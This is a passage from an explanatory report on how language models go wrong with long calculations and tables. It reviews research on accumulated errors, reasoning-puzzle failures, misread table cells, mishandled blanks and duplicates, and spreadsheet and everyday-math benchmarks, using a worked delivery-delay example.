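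A good fit is weaker evidence for the cause of the errors. The standard deviation would grow in proportion to c if the errors from different tokens were all in the same direction, but only in proportion to √c if they were unrelated. Both assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The researchers chose the first because it gave smaller values of q, which are easier to interpret as a number of plausible wrong tokens. Even so, q for the repeated multiply-and-add task was 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro, although the possible answers were the same. For Pro's addition by the fixed method, q was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of tokens.

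They also report that a formula with independent risks for each output token fitted their data poorly. This need not conflict with the result for close carries, because Bie and colleagues kept the number of close carries fixed at 15, so their sums were mostly of similar length. A risk per step that grows with length could easily look constant in such a test. Testing sums with 5, 15 and 30 close carries would show whether p stays the same.

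### Limited composition

Some researchers read the same decline as a sign that models can't really follow a multi-step method. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and that accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. They argue that models match parts of a problem to similar calculations in their training data instead of combining the steps systematically.

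Their main evidence comes from training GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones, and training it on worked steps didn't solve this. When it wrote out its working for four-digit by two-digit problems, a size it hadn't trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers contained at least one mistake in the steps. Random slips in an otherwise sound method would seldom cancel out and leave a correct answer, so accumulated noise doesn't explain this result well.

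Dziri and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why long chains fail. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability ε, and that after a mistake the model has at most a probability ρ of getting back to the right value at the next step. As the chain gets longer, the accuracy approaches a ceiling of at most

ρ/(ρ + ε).

With ε = 2% and ρ = 0.1%, the ceiling is about 5%. The researchers consider a low ρ reasonable because they treat recovery as luck. But if a model checked its work and recovered from a mistake 20% of the time, the ceiling would be 91%. The argument is therefore of little use for judging a reasoning model unless we know how often the model catches its own mistakes.

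Raju and Netrapalli propose that errors come from accumulated noise rather than a limited ability to compose steps. Two of their tasks, multiplication and the choice of non-adjacent entries, come from *Faith and Fate*, and modern reasoning models followed the noise formula on both. These results make it doubtful that current models lack the ability to compose steps, but they don't show that GPT-3 had that ability in 2023.

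### A collapse of reasoning?

The dispute became much more intense in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The study tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks, but almost never with about eight or more.

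The researchers call this a collapse. They also found that models wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. Accumulated errors wouldn't obviously cause this shortening.

Accuracy can drop sharply, however, without any sudden loss of ability. In the Tower of Hanoi, five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. With q = 2 and r = 0.00026, the Raju-Netrapalli formula gives an accuracy of 98% for five disks, 62% for six, 21% for seven and 6% for eight. In the formula, accuracy falls smoothly as the solution gets longer, but each extra disk roughly doubles the solution's length.

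Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models an explicit algorithm for the puzzle, but the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers interpret this as further evidence of limited reasoning. It could equally mean that the models made errors carrying out a plan they had no difficulty finding. Raju and Netrapalli's version of the puzzle also suggests errors in execution. They supplied the rule for every move and shuffled the disk labels to rule out memorized solutions, and accuracy still fell along their curve.

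In a reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 also failed at eight disks at temperature 0, and did slightly better with sampling. Random token choices are therefore an unlikely cause. Accumulated noise could still be the cause, because in Raju and Netrapalli's account the errors arise in the activations, before the software picks a token.

Other critics questioned the test itself. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the original puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the River Crossing puzzle to smaller sizes, and say most models still fail at those. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which models solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks with very high accuracy by writing a short program instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Knowing the method and carrying out thousands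 of steps are different abilities. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps.

Studies of individual mistakes have found different kinds of error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) sorted the failures of 12 models on eight long tasks. In 35% of the sampled cases, a model put a single element in the wrong position and carried the mistake forward. The paper attributes this to attention spread too thinly over a long text, much as Raju and Netrapalli do. *LEAD* (2026) examined OpenAI's o4-mini and found that most of its errors in the Tower of Hanoi came from choosing the wrong move. In another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, most came from recording the new position incorrectly, especially when it contained long runs of identical pieces. A wrong choice can still be a slip in applying a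 known rule, so the Hanoi result doesn't show whether the model's reasoning failed.

Length can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but went wrong after about four moves in a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. In the Tower of Hanoi, it also failed earlier with 12 disks than with ten, before move 50. Neither formula predicts that earlier failure if the model uses the same method for both sizes. The model may have changed its method, as Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have done when adding numbers. Testing this would require making the model use the same method at both sizes and comparing where it makes its first mistake.

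## Taking the wrong rows or values from a table

A model can do every sum correctly and still give a wrong answer because it used the wrong numbers. North's recorded delays are 12, 18 and 27 minutes, which average 19. If a model leaves out April's delay of 27, it gets (12 + 18)/2 = 15. If it takes South's February delay of 24 instead of North's 18, it gets (12 + 24 + 27)/3 = 21. A rough estimate would expose most shifted digits in a long sum, but it would not catch these errors, because both results lie between North's shortest and longest delays.

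### A table as a line of text

Many programs export tables as CSV, a format that gives each row its own line and puts commas between the cells. In CSV, the delay table looks like this:

```
Depot,Month,Delay (minutes)
North,Jan,12
South,Jan,30
North,Feb,18
North,Mar,
South,Feb,24
North,Apr,27
```

The model receives the table as a string, in which a line break is just another token. To find North's delay in February, the model has to use the row that contains both "North" and "Feb". Three other rows contain "North", and South's February row contains "Feb". Attention isn't a strict filter, so a row that matches only one of the two words can still influence the answer. The blank cell can also cause an error, because the next number after "North,Mar," is 24, which belongs to South.

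Columns are harder to follow than rows. On a screen the delays sit below one another, but in the string other cells separate them, and the heading "Delay (minutes)" appears only once, at the top. In a table with 50 columns, a model may have to keep track of dozens of commas to match a number to its heading. Xing, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MMTU*, a collection of about 28,000 questions on 25 table tasks. They asked GPT-4o for the value of a single cell, and it was right 81% of the time with 50 rows and 5 columns, but only 43% of the time with 5 rows and 50 columns. They think models trained mostly on ordinary text, which runs in one direction, are worse at reading vertically.

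In *Large Language Models are Complex Table Parsers*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2023) examined 100 wrong answers that GPT-3.5 gave about tables with merged cells and several levels of headings. Most of the errors came from choosing the wrong row and column headings, or too few. Sometimes the model found the right headings but still took the wrong cell.

### How often models misread a table

The most detailed measurements come from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (a different group from the one that built GSM-ALT). They define a data referencing error as a failure to locate or cite information from the table correctly, and distinguish two kinds. An incorrect citation is a value that doesn't match the table, such as South's 24 used for North in February. The model may have taken the value from another row or column, copied it wrongly or made it up. Omitted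 information is a part of the table that the question requires but the model left out, such as April.

Checking thousands of long responses by hand would have taken too much work, so the researchers used another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the judge. They gave it the table, the question, the response and the correct answer, and told it to ignore mistakes in reasoning or arithmetic. They split long chains of thought wherever the tested model wrote "Wait" and had the judge check one piece at a time.

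The judge accepted wrong answers too readily when it wasn't given the correct one. In one example, the question was which country had won the most silver medals. The table listed 7 gold medals and 3 silver for the Soviet Union, with asterisks around the 7. A model reported 7 silver medals for the Soviet Union and named it the winner. The judge found this error only when it was given the correct answer.

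Three annotators checked 100 of the judge's decisions and considered 92.67% of them correct on average. Mistakes at that rate could noticeably change a low error rate like the 5.71% in the table below, but not a rate of 46%. The table covers seven of the models on WikiTableQuestions (WTQ), a standard set of questions about Wikipedia tables. All seven are open models that answered in text, without running code.

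| Model | Correct answers | Responses with a data referencing error | Wrong answers that contain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.4% | 5.71% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 14.04% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 16.18% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.3% | 17.56% | 23.6% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.1% | 19.29% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.8% | 35.52% | 56.4% |
| Llama4-Scout | 55.7% | 46.48% | 72.8% |

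The rate also depends on the questions. Qwen3-8B made data referencing errors in 10.55% of its responses on TableBench, another general question set, but in 33.57% on FinQA, which asks about tables in company accounts. These tables often list the same items for several years side by side, which may make their columns easy to confuse, though Yang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models misread tables less often, but most of the improvement comes between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Size predicts accuracy poorly across families. Llama4-Scout did worst, although it is much larger than the Qwen3 models. It isn't a reasoning model, and the researchers ran a version compressed to 4 bits, which may have made it less accurate.

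Reasoning models also make these errors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B made them in 46.04% of its responses, almost as often as Llama4-Scout. The measure counts any response with at least one error, so a model that copies more values into its working has more chances to get one wrong.

Training a model on table questions can make its answers more accurate without making it better at citing data from the table. Table-R1-Zero-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way, had an accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 43.3% for the original, but its rate of data referencing errors was slightly higher. Yang and colleagues conclude that citing a table correctly is a separate ability from answering questions about it.

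### Warnings and second looks

When the researchers added an instruction to use only the table, omit or miscite nothing, and make sure every cited value matched exactly, Qwen3-8B's error rate on WTQ fell from 14.04% to 12.50%. Its accuracy rose from 77.14% to 77.51%. On a test of 4,344 questions, that is about 67 fewer responses with an error and 16 more correct answers.

Asking a model to check its work may not help much, because it can repeat its first misreading. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to count the first places in a table of cycling results. The table has 20 rows, 17 of them with a first place, but the model listed only 19 rows and counted 16 first places. It then went through the rows twice more, the second time numbering them from zero, and got 16 each time.

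The model missed the row recording Chris Hoy's sprint win in Manchester on 30 October 2009. The row above it differs only in the rider's name, Victoria Pendleton. Once the model had written a list without Hoy's row, it could draw on that list as well as the table. Yang and colleagues observe that models often rely more on what they have already written than on the original table. Three matching counts in one chain of thought are therefore much weaker evidence than three separate counts.

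The cause is still uncertain. In preliminary experiments, increasing the model's attention to the whole table just before it cited a value reduced later errors. This fits the idea that the model gives the table too little weight, but the researchers did not run the experiment on a larger scale.

### Right answers from misread tables

Many responses that contain a data referencing error still end with the right answer. For Qwen3-8B on WTQ, 46.9% of the responses with an error did so. Out of every 100 responses, about seven misread the table but were right, about seven misread it and were wrong, and about 15 were wrong for some other reason.

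A misread value is often close enough to the true one that the result doesn't change. In one test, Qwen3-8B was asked whether one method scored higher than another. It copied the second method's score as 0.704 instead of 0.714, but the first method had scored 0.763, so the comparison didn't change. Similarly, a model that read South's longest delay as 34 minutes instead of 30 would still correctly identify South as having the longest delay.

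The kind of answer also affects how often a response with a data referencing error is still right. For Qwen3-8B, 65.57% of such responses were right on SciTab, where the model decides whether a claim about a scientific table is true or false, compared with 13.43% on TableBench. With only two possible answers on SciTab, a model can easily be right by luck. Both percentages may be too low, because a correct final answer could make the judge more likely to miss errors in the working.

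For the same reason, an error found in a wrong answer didn't necessarily cause it. About a third of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on WTQ contain a data referencing error, compared with roughly 9% of its right answers. Some of that gap may reflect difficulty, since a model is more likely both to misread a value and to misunderstand the question when the table is large and confusing. A response can also misquote a figure that doesn't affect the answer, then make a separate mistake in the final division.

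Removing the errors gives a better estimate of how much they lower accuracy. When Yang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B rewrite the passages that the judge rejected, its accuracy on WTQ rose from 77.1% to 78.9%. This gain of 1.8 points is much smaller than the 7.5% of responses that misread the table and were wrong, although some rewritten passages may still have contained errors. The effect was larger for weaker models. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 54.8% to 66.7% on TableBench. In both cases the judge had the correct answer, which a model checking responses for an ordinary user would not have.

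### Wrong rows and missed filters

*TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 700 questions about tables. In simple lookups, models often chose a cell from the right column but the wrong row. They also sometimes ignored a condition in the question. With the delay table, for example, a model that ignored "at North" would average all five recorded delays and get 111/5 = 22.2 minutes.

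The same mistake affects comparisons, where a model may find the largest value among the wrong rows. Lists may have missing or extra items. Counts and sums tend to be slightly off because the model skipped a row or used one twice. A slightly wrong total may therefore come from correct arithmetic on the wrong rows, and a reader can't tell from the total alone whether the model skipped a row or carried a digit incorrectly.

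Ahsan and colleagues don't report how often each kind of error occurred. Given tables as text, GPT-5.2 answered 57% to 58% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 65% to 66%. These figures are a poor guide to everyday use. Half the questions were included because these two models had answered them correctly in at most three of six attempts, and the scoring rejected correct answers that came with extra words.

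MMTU breaks down errors by cause, though for a wider range of tasks that includes writing code and matching entries across tables. Xing and colleagues sampled ten questions per task and attributed 38% of the errors to misunderstanding the table, 28% to reasoning or coding, 18% to wrong facts and 15% to other causes. In one case, a model chose the right operation but miscounted the columns and applied it to the fifth instead of the sixth.

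They also had OpenAI's o4-mini sort about 11,000 of its own wrong answers. The largest category was reasoning and coding errors (40.3%), followed by misunderstanding the table (25.6%). The most common single error was losing track of the row or column, with a reported share of 28.3%. That figure can't be right if the whole category it belongs to accounts for only 25.6%, so the share can only be estimated at about a quarter.

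### Finding one cell in a large table

The clearest measurement on a leading model also comes from MMTU, in the test where the model has to return a single cell from a long table. The prompts are 11,000 to 72,000 tokens long, and the task requires no calculation.

| Model (2025 test) | Reasoning model? | Correct cells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | No | 54.6% |
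| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 44.6% |

GPT-5 got about one cell in twelve wrong. If a question required three cells from such a table and the errors were independent, the model would get all three right about 78% of the time (0.92³). The delay table is far smaller, so a current model should seldom misread it. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may well do better on large tables.

Reasoning seems to help a great deal here, unlike in the comparison of small models on WTQ. Xing and colleagues conclude from the models' chains of thought that reasoning models do well partly because they split a large table into smaller pieces with only the relevant rows and columns. But all four models did worse on MMTU as a whole when the tables were longer.

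Retrieving a fact from a long table is much harder for models than retrieving one from a long document. Xing and colleagues note that leading models now get close to perfect scores on the usual test, which hides one sentence in a long text. That sentence is easy to distinguish from the text around it, whereas a table cell is surrounded by hundreds of similar cells. A good score on long documents therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can read a long spreadsheet.

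### Does the format matter?

The same table can be given to a model as CSV, HTML, Markdown or JSON. The format made only a modest difference for Qwen3-8B on WTQ. Data referencing errors appeared in 14.04% of responses with JSON, 14.34% with Markdown and 17.54% with CSV.

Other tests differ on which format is best. In MMTU, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did about equally well with Markdown, CSV and JSON, and somewhat worse with HTML. JSON helped the two models without reasoning, apparently because it shows more clearly which column a value belongs to. That advantage depends on how the JSON is written. Some versions repeat the column name beside every value, while others, apparently including the one Yang and colleagues used, list each row's values without names.

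In TABVERSE, by contrast, HTML was often the best text format. When asked to copy a row identified only by its number, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did far better with HTML than with LaTeX. Most of the other models did badly at this task in every format.

| Text format | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | 84.4% | 59.9% |
| Markdown | 25.1% | 49.8% |
| LaTeX, used for scientific papers | 3.5% | 5.9% |

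These scores exaggerate how often the models confuse rows. The test numbers rows from zero, excluding the header, so a model that counts the header as row zero will copy the row above the right one. The scoring also rejects a correct row with an extra bar at the end. HTML has a tag for header cells, which could explain part of its lead. On ordinary questions, where users identify a row by what it contains, GPT-5.2 scored 57.4% with HTML, 58.0% with Markdown and 57.3% with LaTeX.

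HTML may have come last in one test and first in the other partly because the tables differed in size. HTML puts tags around every cell, which adds a lot of text for the model to search in MMTU's very long tables. Neither study tested this explanation directly. For short tables, the evidence gives little reason to prefer one format over another.

### Row order and distance

Reordering the rows of the delay table doesn't change the average at North, but it can change a model's answer. Xing and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the tables in MMTU and found that all four models in the comparison did worse, including GPT-5. Shuffling columns lowered scores more than shuffling rows, even though the researchers left the first three columns in place.

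*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) examined more closely which rows models overlook, using tables with faults such as missing values, impossible values and inconsistent formats. The models had to name every row with a fault that could affect the answer to a given question. An attempt succeeded only if it included all of these rows, and naming extra ones carried no penalty.

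In the first experiment, the researchers kept the faulty rows together and moved them from the beginning of the table to the end. In the second, they spread the faulty rows further apart but kept their average position the same. Each model did both experiments twice, once by reading alone and once with the option of inspecting the table in Python. The results table shows how often each model found all the faulty rows.

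| Model | Python? | Near the start | Near the end | Close together | Spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | No | 61.1% | 72.8% | 72.3% | 56.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | No | 47.8% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 43.9% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 46.3% |
| Qwen Plus | Yes | 66.1% | 73.3% | 72.1% | 69.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Yes | 38.3% | 43.3% | 44.4% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 68.9% | 72.2% | 70.2% | 68.2% |

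When the models only read the table, all three found the faulty rows more often near the end of the table, by 11.6 to 16.7 percentage points. One possible reason is that the last rows are closest to where the model writes its answer, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't test this without access to the models' activations. Spreading the faulty rows out lowered the success rate by 7.9 to 16.2 points. Both effects were smaller when the models used Python. The experiments used only about 60 cases, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

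Finding a faulty value is harder than looking one up, because the model must also recognize that something is wrong with it. The results therefore don't show how often a model would miss North's April delay in an ordinary table, but they do show that the position of the relevant rows can matter. In the delay table, there are South rows between the North rows. Sorting the table by depot would put the North rows together, which might help, although nobody has tested this for simple averages.

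Zhang and colleagues also built a workflow based on these findings. A model inspects five shuffled copies of the table for faults, and software merges the results. The model then checks each fault and decides how to handle it before answering. Across five models, accuracy was 3.8 to 18.5 points higher than with Python alone. The gain can't be attributed to shuffling alone, because the workflow also included detailed instructions for handling faults.

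Handling the faults was a serious problem in itself. In an experiment on 154 cases, the researchers marked every relevant fault in the table and told the models that the marks were correct. Accuracy was only slightly different from accuracy with the unmarked table. When people had repaired the faults or removed the rows beyond repair, models with Python scored 39.0 to 59.1 points higher than with the marked tables. In the delay table, a mark on the empty March cell would show that a value is missing, but the model would still have to choose whether to skip the month, count it as zero or guess a number.

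## Wrong totals, averages, units and rounding

A model can find every North row and copy every delay correctly but still get North's average wrong by counting the blank month as zero. It adds 12, 18, 0 and 27, divides the total of 57 by four months instead of three, and answers 14.25 minutes. Errors of this kind occur after the model has the right data. Some are arithmetic mistakes, but many come from decisions the question left open, such as whether an empty month counts or how many decimals to keep.

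### Blanks, repeated rows and subtotals

Several different mistakes can spoil the average at North.

| Calculation | Result (minutes) | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| (12 + 18 + 27)/3 | 19 | None |
| (12 + 18 + 0 + 27)/4 | 14.25 | Counting the blank month as zero |
| 47/3 | 15.67 | Losing a carry in the total |
| (12 + 18 + 27 + 27)/4 | 21 | Counting April twice |

All three wrong answers look plausible, and a reader can't tell from the number alone which mistake produced it. For example, a model would also get 21 if it used South's February delay instead of North's.

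Counting a blank as zero leaves the total at 57 but lowers the average and makes North's shortest delay zero. If n cells contain a figure and m are blank, the average falls to n/(n + m) of its correct value, which here is three-quarters of 19, or 14.25. The total of 57 includes only recorded delays, so if deliveries ran late in March and nobody wrote it down, the real total is higher.

A repeated row nearly always changes the total but may hardly affect the average. An extra copy of a value v moves the average of n values by

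(v − average)/(n + 1).

A second copy of April's 27 minutes therefore raises North's average by 2 minutes, while a second copy of February's 18 minutes lowers it by a quarter of a minute. A repeated row isn't always a mistake, since two identical rows could record two late deliveries in the same month. Without something like a delivery number, neither a model nor a person can tell whether the repetition is a mistake.

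Subtotals cause the same kind of double counting. If someone added a row reading "North total, 57" to the delay table, a model that summed the whole column would get 168 minutes instead of 111.

### Averaging the averages

South's two delays, 30 and 24 minutes, average 27 minutes. A model asked for the average delay over both depots might average the two depot averages and get (19 + 27)/2 = 23 minutes. The correct average, taken over all five recorded delays, is 111/5 = 22.2 minutes.

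The first calculation gives each depot equal weight, although North has three recorded delays and South has two. To get from group averages to the average of all the values, each group's average has to count in proportion to its size:

(3 × 19 + 2 × 27)/5 = 22.2.

Both figures can be useful. The average delay across all records is 22.2 minutes. The average of the depots' own averages is 23 minutes, which a manager might prefer when comparing sites. An answer that gives either number without saying how it was calculated is easy to misread. The gap is small here because the depots have similar numbers of records. If North had 300 records and its average stayed the same, the average across all records would drop to about 19.05 minutes, while the average of the averages would still be 23.

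### Larger tables, worse totals

Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, measured how accuracy on totals and averages changes with table size. They tested four small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, marked the text answers. In a check against human verdicts, it accepted 95.8% of the correct answers and rejected 99.2% of the wrong ones.

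GPT-4o-mini did best on the larger tables. Its scores were as follows.

| Table size (tokens) | Look up a value | Count | Sum | Average | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.6% | 70.6% | 54.5% | 48.5% | 36.7% |
| 2,000 | 69.5% | 57.1% | 37.8% | 39.9% | 33.0% |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 49.8% | 35.9% | 32.8% | 36.7% |
| 6,000 | 68.5% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 17.7% | 35.5% |
| 8,000 | 64.0% | 32.2% | 14.8% | 15.2% | 39.6% |

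Between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, lookups became only slightly less accurate, but the share of correct sums fell by more than half. A sum needs every matching row, so each additional row is another chance to miss a value or add it wrongly, whereas a lookup needs one cell however long the table is. The test doesn't separate missed values from addition errors. Averages were about as accurate as sums, which suggests that the final division added few errors.

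Two of the columns are harder to explain. Lookups scored low in the smallest tables, perhaps because the questions weren't equally difficult at each size. GPT-4o-mini did no worse on "subtract" questions when the tables were large, even though these can require more than a single subtraction. One example asks for the average difference between arrival and departure delays for all of an airline's flights.

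The small models' scores fell much further. Between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 56.8% to 1.5% on sums and from 55.8% to 8.1% on averages. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 sometimes wrote Python code instead of an answer, and Llama occasionally produced nothing meaningful, so the scores understate how well the models can add.

The question format also made a large difference. In an earlier multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 30 percentage points higher on averages and 60 points higher on subtractions at the largest size. A model that can compare a rough result with a few listed options doesn't need to calculate exactly.

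Accuracy depends on a table's shape as well as its size. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of columns while keeping the number of tokens the same. Models working without code did better on wide tables with few rows than on narrow tables with many. Xing and colleagues found wide tables harder for GPT-4o when they asked it for a single cell. The two results are compatible because a model usually calculates a total row by row, so more rows mean more steps.

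### When values are missing or repeated

Wolff and Hulsebos also altered their tables by deleting one value needed to answer the question, repeating some rows, or shuffling the columns. The table shows accuracy before and after each change for two of the small models.

| Change | Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value missing | Sum | 16% → 8% | 13% → 16% |
| One value missing | Average | 17% → 11% | 11% → 19% |
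| Repeated rows | Sum | 41% → 20% | 30% → 31% |
| Repeated rows | Average | 36% → 17% | 36% → 20% |
| Shuffled columns | Sum | 41% → 30% | 30% → 28% |
| Shuffled columns | Average | 36% → 28% | 36% → 32% |

The starting scores are lower for missing values because those tables had 4,000 tokens instead of 2,000. Repeated rows hurt Llama the most, while shuffled columns had a milder effect on both models.

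The results for missing values need careful interpretation because the answer key in effect treats a missing value as zero. This doesn't affect sums, but averages may still count the blank as one of the values. In that case, the correct average at North would be 14.25 minutes, and a model that sensibly answered 19 would be marked wrong. Qwen's apparent improvement on averages could therefore reflect either better or worse handling of blanks.

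Qwen's steady score on sums with repeated rows is also surprising, since it mentioned the repetition in only 8% of its answers. The researchers chose the rows at random, so some repeats were probably irrelevant to the question. Both models pointed out missing values far more often, in 44% of sums and 51% of averages. Llama mentioned repeated rows in only 27% of sums and 11% of averages, so users can't assume the data has no duplicates just because the answer doesn't mention any.

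Gu and colleagues avoided the ambiguity about blanks by writing tasks in which each fault has one objectively correct remedy. Depending on the fault, the model should either drop the row or recover the value from the rest of the table, for example by calculating a missing body mass index (BMI) from the person's height and weight. No fault affected more than 10% of a table's rows, and the prompt told the models which kinds of fault to look for. The table shows how two reasoning models from 2025 performed without using code.

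| Fault in the table | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 71.7% |
| Mixed units or formats | 73.6% | 56.6% |
| Obvious errors, such as −1 for a fare | 58.5% | 56.6% |
| Implausibly extreme values | 56.2% | 47.9% |
| Missing values | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| Contradictions between cells | 32.1% | 42.9% |

Each percentage comes from only about 50 questions, so small differences between the models mean little. The drop from clean tables to tables with missing values is too large to be due to chance, at least for o4-mini.

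Bad arithmetic isn't the main reason for that drop, since o4-mini with Python answered every question about the clean tables correctly but only 50.9% of those about tables with missing values. Gu and colleagues observed that models with code often applied a standard routine, such as deleting every row with a blank. That works for North's average, because the delay table has no other information about what happened in March. If the table also listed scheduled and actual arrival times, deleting the row would discard a delay the model could have calculated.

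### Totals in financial spreadsheets

A model reading a business spreadsheet often has to calculate a separate total or average for each group of rows. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 artificial spreadsheets based on the layouts of eight real ones from private equity firms, which buy companies through investment funds. The largest lists 152 companies in eight funds. The researchers gave each spreadsheet to ten model configurations as comma-separated text and asked about 500 questions in all. They did not test code execution, which they left for later work.

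| Type of question | Example | All ten configurations | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | A company's value when the fund bought it | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| Aggregation | Average purchase value per fund | 53.7% | 76.2% |
| Counting | Number of companies in each fund | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Sorting | Companies in order of earnings | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Complex aggregation | Median ratio of debt to earnings | 19.6% | 33.3% |

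The fall from 89.1% to 19.6% is a poor summary of what current models can do, because the ten configurations include GPT-3.5-Turbo, released in January 2024, which couldn't fit six of the spreadsheets into its context window and got no points for them. The best three were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, all released between December 2025 and February 2026.

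"Complex aggregation" is also a single question, which the researchers asked about 23 of the spreadsheets. To answer it, a model has to divide net debt by earnings for every company, sort the ratios and take the median, or middle value. The best single model answered correctly for 11 of the 23 spreadsheets (47.8%). The low score shows that this calculation is hard for models, but one question can't show how well they handle complicated statistics in general.

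Ravnik and colleagues think that faulty reasoning and calculation cause more of the errors than misreading does, but misread values could still explain many of the wrong averages. Their evidence is that four of the five best models correctly answered every question about a single company's purchase value. However, each model answered only about 70 of these questions, three per spreadsheet, and a perfect score on 70 questions is compatible with an error rate of about 4%. At that rate, a model would read 20 values without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). The researchers plan to separate the two causes in future experiments.

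The best three models did better on aggregation than on counting, which is also odd because an average requires a correct count. One reason is that some aggregation questions ask only for the largest value or the latest date. Another may be that the scoring accepts numerical answers within 5% of the correct one. If a model leaves out one company from a fund of 15, its count is 6.7% too low, but its average may shift by much less.

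Some of the spreadsheets have summary rows with each fund's average or median. These rows could mislead a model in the same way as the "North total" row, but a model could also read the answer directly from them. The spreadsheet with the highest accuracy, 86.2%, has such rows. In another case, accuracy was 63.1% on a version with summary rows and 67.2% on one without them, though the two versions also differed in other ways.

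Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.2's overall accuracy from 57.7% to 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 66.7% to 80.2%. Ravnik and colleagues caution that a provider's reasoning mode can change several things at once, including how the model uses tools.

### Everyday calculations

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) asked five chatbots 500 practical questions in October 2025, on subjects such as loans, health and physics. It used the public chat interfaces and doesn't report whether any chatbot ran code.

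| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% |
| Grok 4 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% |

Most of the ORCA benchmark's researchers work for Omni Calculator, which runs a website of online calculators, and the answer key consists of those calculators' results. The company has an interest in showing that chatbots can't replace a calculator. In its report, *The ORCA Benchmark Evaluates How Well AIs Deal with Everyday Math*, the company warns readers to expect about four wrong answers in ten. That is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use, because the researchers left out the most trivial questions and required an exact match with the calculator's displayed result. In a second round in early 2026, Gemini 3 Flash got 72.8% right and Grok 4.1 got 60.2%, slightly less than its predecessor.

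Herambourg and colleagues attribute 34.7% of the errors in the 2025 round to rounding or precision and 33.4% to calculation. Wrong formulas account for 13.4%, wrong assumptions for 11.8% and wrong inputs for 4.7%.

Some calculation errors are indisputable. In a lottery that draws 6 balls from 76, the chance of matching exactly five is 1 in 520,521, but ChatGPT-5 answered 1 in 401,397. When Gemini converted 987654321/12345689 to a mixed number, it gave a remainder of 12,334,890 instead of 12,344,890. Only the ten-thousands digit is wrong, and it is one too low, as if the model had borrowed one extra time when subtracting.

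Newer models probably make fewer of these errors. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test, reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their multiplications right in June 2026. The hardest was a product of two nine-digit numbers, which no model had solved in May 2025.

Other answers count as wrong only because the chatbot and the calculator made different assumptions. One question describes a 35-year-old who has $40,000, saves $500 a month until age 67 and earns 7% a year, compounded annually. Omni's calculator gives $1,009,919.76, while Grok 4 gave $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues blame a slip in Grok's calculation of the growth on the original $40,000, but that slip changes the result by less than $50, and the two answers differ by more than $46,000.

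The timing of the deposits explains the whole gap. After 32 years, the original $40,000 has grown to 40,000 × 1.07³² = $348,610.83. If each year's savings of $6,000 go in at the end of the year, they grow to

6,000 × (1.07³² − 1)/0.07 = $661,308.93,

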